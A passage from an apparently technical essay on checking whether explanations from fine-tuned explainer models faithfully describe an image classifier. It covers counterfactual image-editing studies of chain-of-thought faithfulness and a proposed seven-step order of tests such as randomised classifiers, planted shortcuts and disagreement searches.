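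With real images, researchers have to search for inputs on which the two classifiers differ. They can run both on scans from other hospitals and on images with parts missing, and keep those where the outputs differ most. They can also create such an input by changing an image along the gradient of the difference. For f0 and f1 this would strengthen the tag and fade the lesion, but in a deep network it could produce a faint pattern that no real scan contains. It is safer to allow only changes that a scan could plausibly show.

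Image editors can now make some of those changes, although the editing can itself affect the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed one object from a photograph and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned that object when its removal shifted the answer. As a control, the same editor reproduced the image without removing anything, which shifted the answers less than removing the object did. The study used more than 5,000 image pairs and eight models that read images and text. Explanations written after the answer tracked the influence of the removed object better than reasoning written before it.

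The study also shows that its simplest measure can hide poor explanations, because it counts a failure only if removing the object changes the answer and the explanation omits the object. If removal changes 5 per cent of the answers, a model that never mentions the object still scores 0.95. The researchers therefore also report how often the explanation mentions the object when the answer changes. CCMR, the score for CAuSE's sentences, can't test the stated reason.

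If a search finds no disagreement, f1's explanation can be used for f0 on inputs like those tested, but it could still fail on others. Hase and colleagues warned that a model's output on a combination of features absent from its training data may be a poor guide to what it learned. But a patient whose scan shows such a combination will still receive f0's output.

### An order for the tests

Someone who receives a fine-tuned explainer could apply these tests in the following order. This procedure is a synthesis that none of these teams has proposed.

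1. Find out which classifier made the decisions and get its stored weights. Compare its answers with those of the classifier that came with the explainer, on ordinary inputs and on unusual combinations of features. This catches an explanation of f1 that someone presents as an explanation of f0. If nobody kept f0's weights, the remaining steps can test the explanations only against f1.

2. List every score that the developers used in the loss, to filter training examples or to choose settings, and don't count those scores as evidence. Check the remaining scores on two models that give the same answers for different reasons. This catches scores that training has inflated and scores that can't tell a true explanation from a false one.

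3. Train the explainer again on a fully randomised classifier and on one trained with shuffled labels. This catches explanations that come from the images, the explainer's starting weights or the loss. The cost is often modest: FastSHAP's copy and explainer took about two and a half hours to train on Imagenette.

4. Train the explainer again on a classifier with a planted reason, and on a similar classifier that ignores the planted feature. Include a reason that people would find implausible, such as a tag, and one that consists of something missing. This catches a loss that hides shortcuts, including a moderate preference for human-sounding reasons that step 3 can miss. It also catches heatmaps that mark a feature whether or not the classifier uses it.

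5. If the explanation selects parts of the input, judge the selections with a network trained on random masks, such as EVAL-X, or with the stricter STRIPE-X. This catches selections that encode the answer.

6. Find or make inputs on which f0 disagrees with f1, or with the fine-tuned copy if the explainer learned from one, and check the explanation against f0's answers. This catches explanations that are true only of the substitute.

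7. Ask an observer to predict f0's answers to new inputs without an explanation, with the explainer's explanation and with one from an unrelated model. Include inputs that separate features which usually occur together. This catches explanations that are too vague to use, and those so generic that another model's would do as well.
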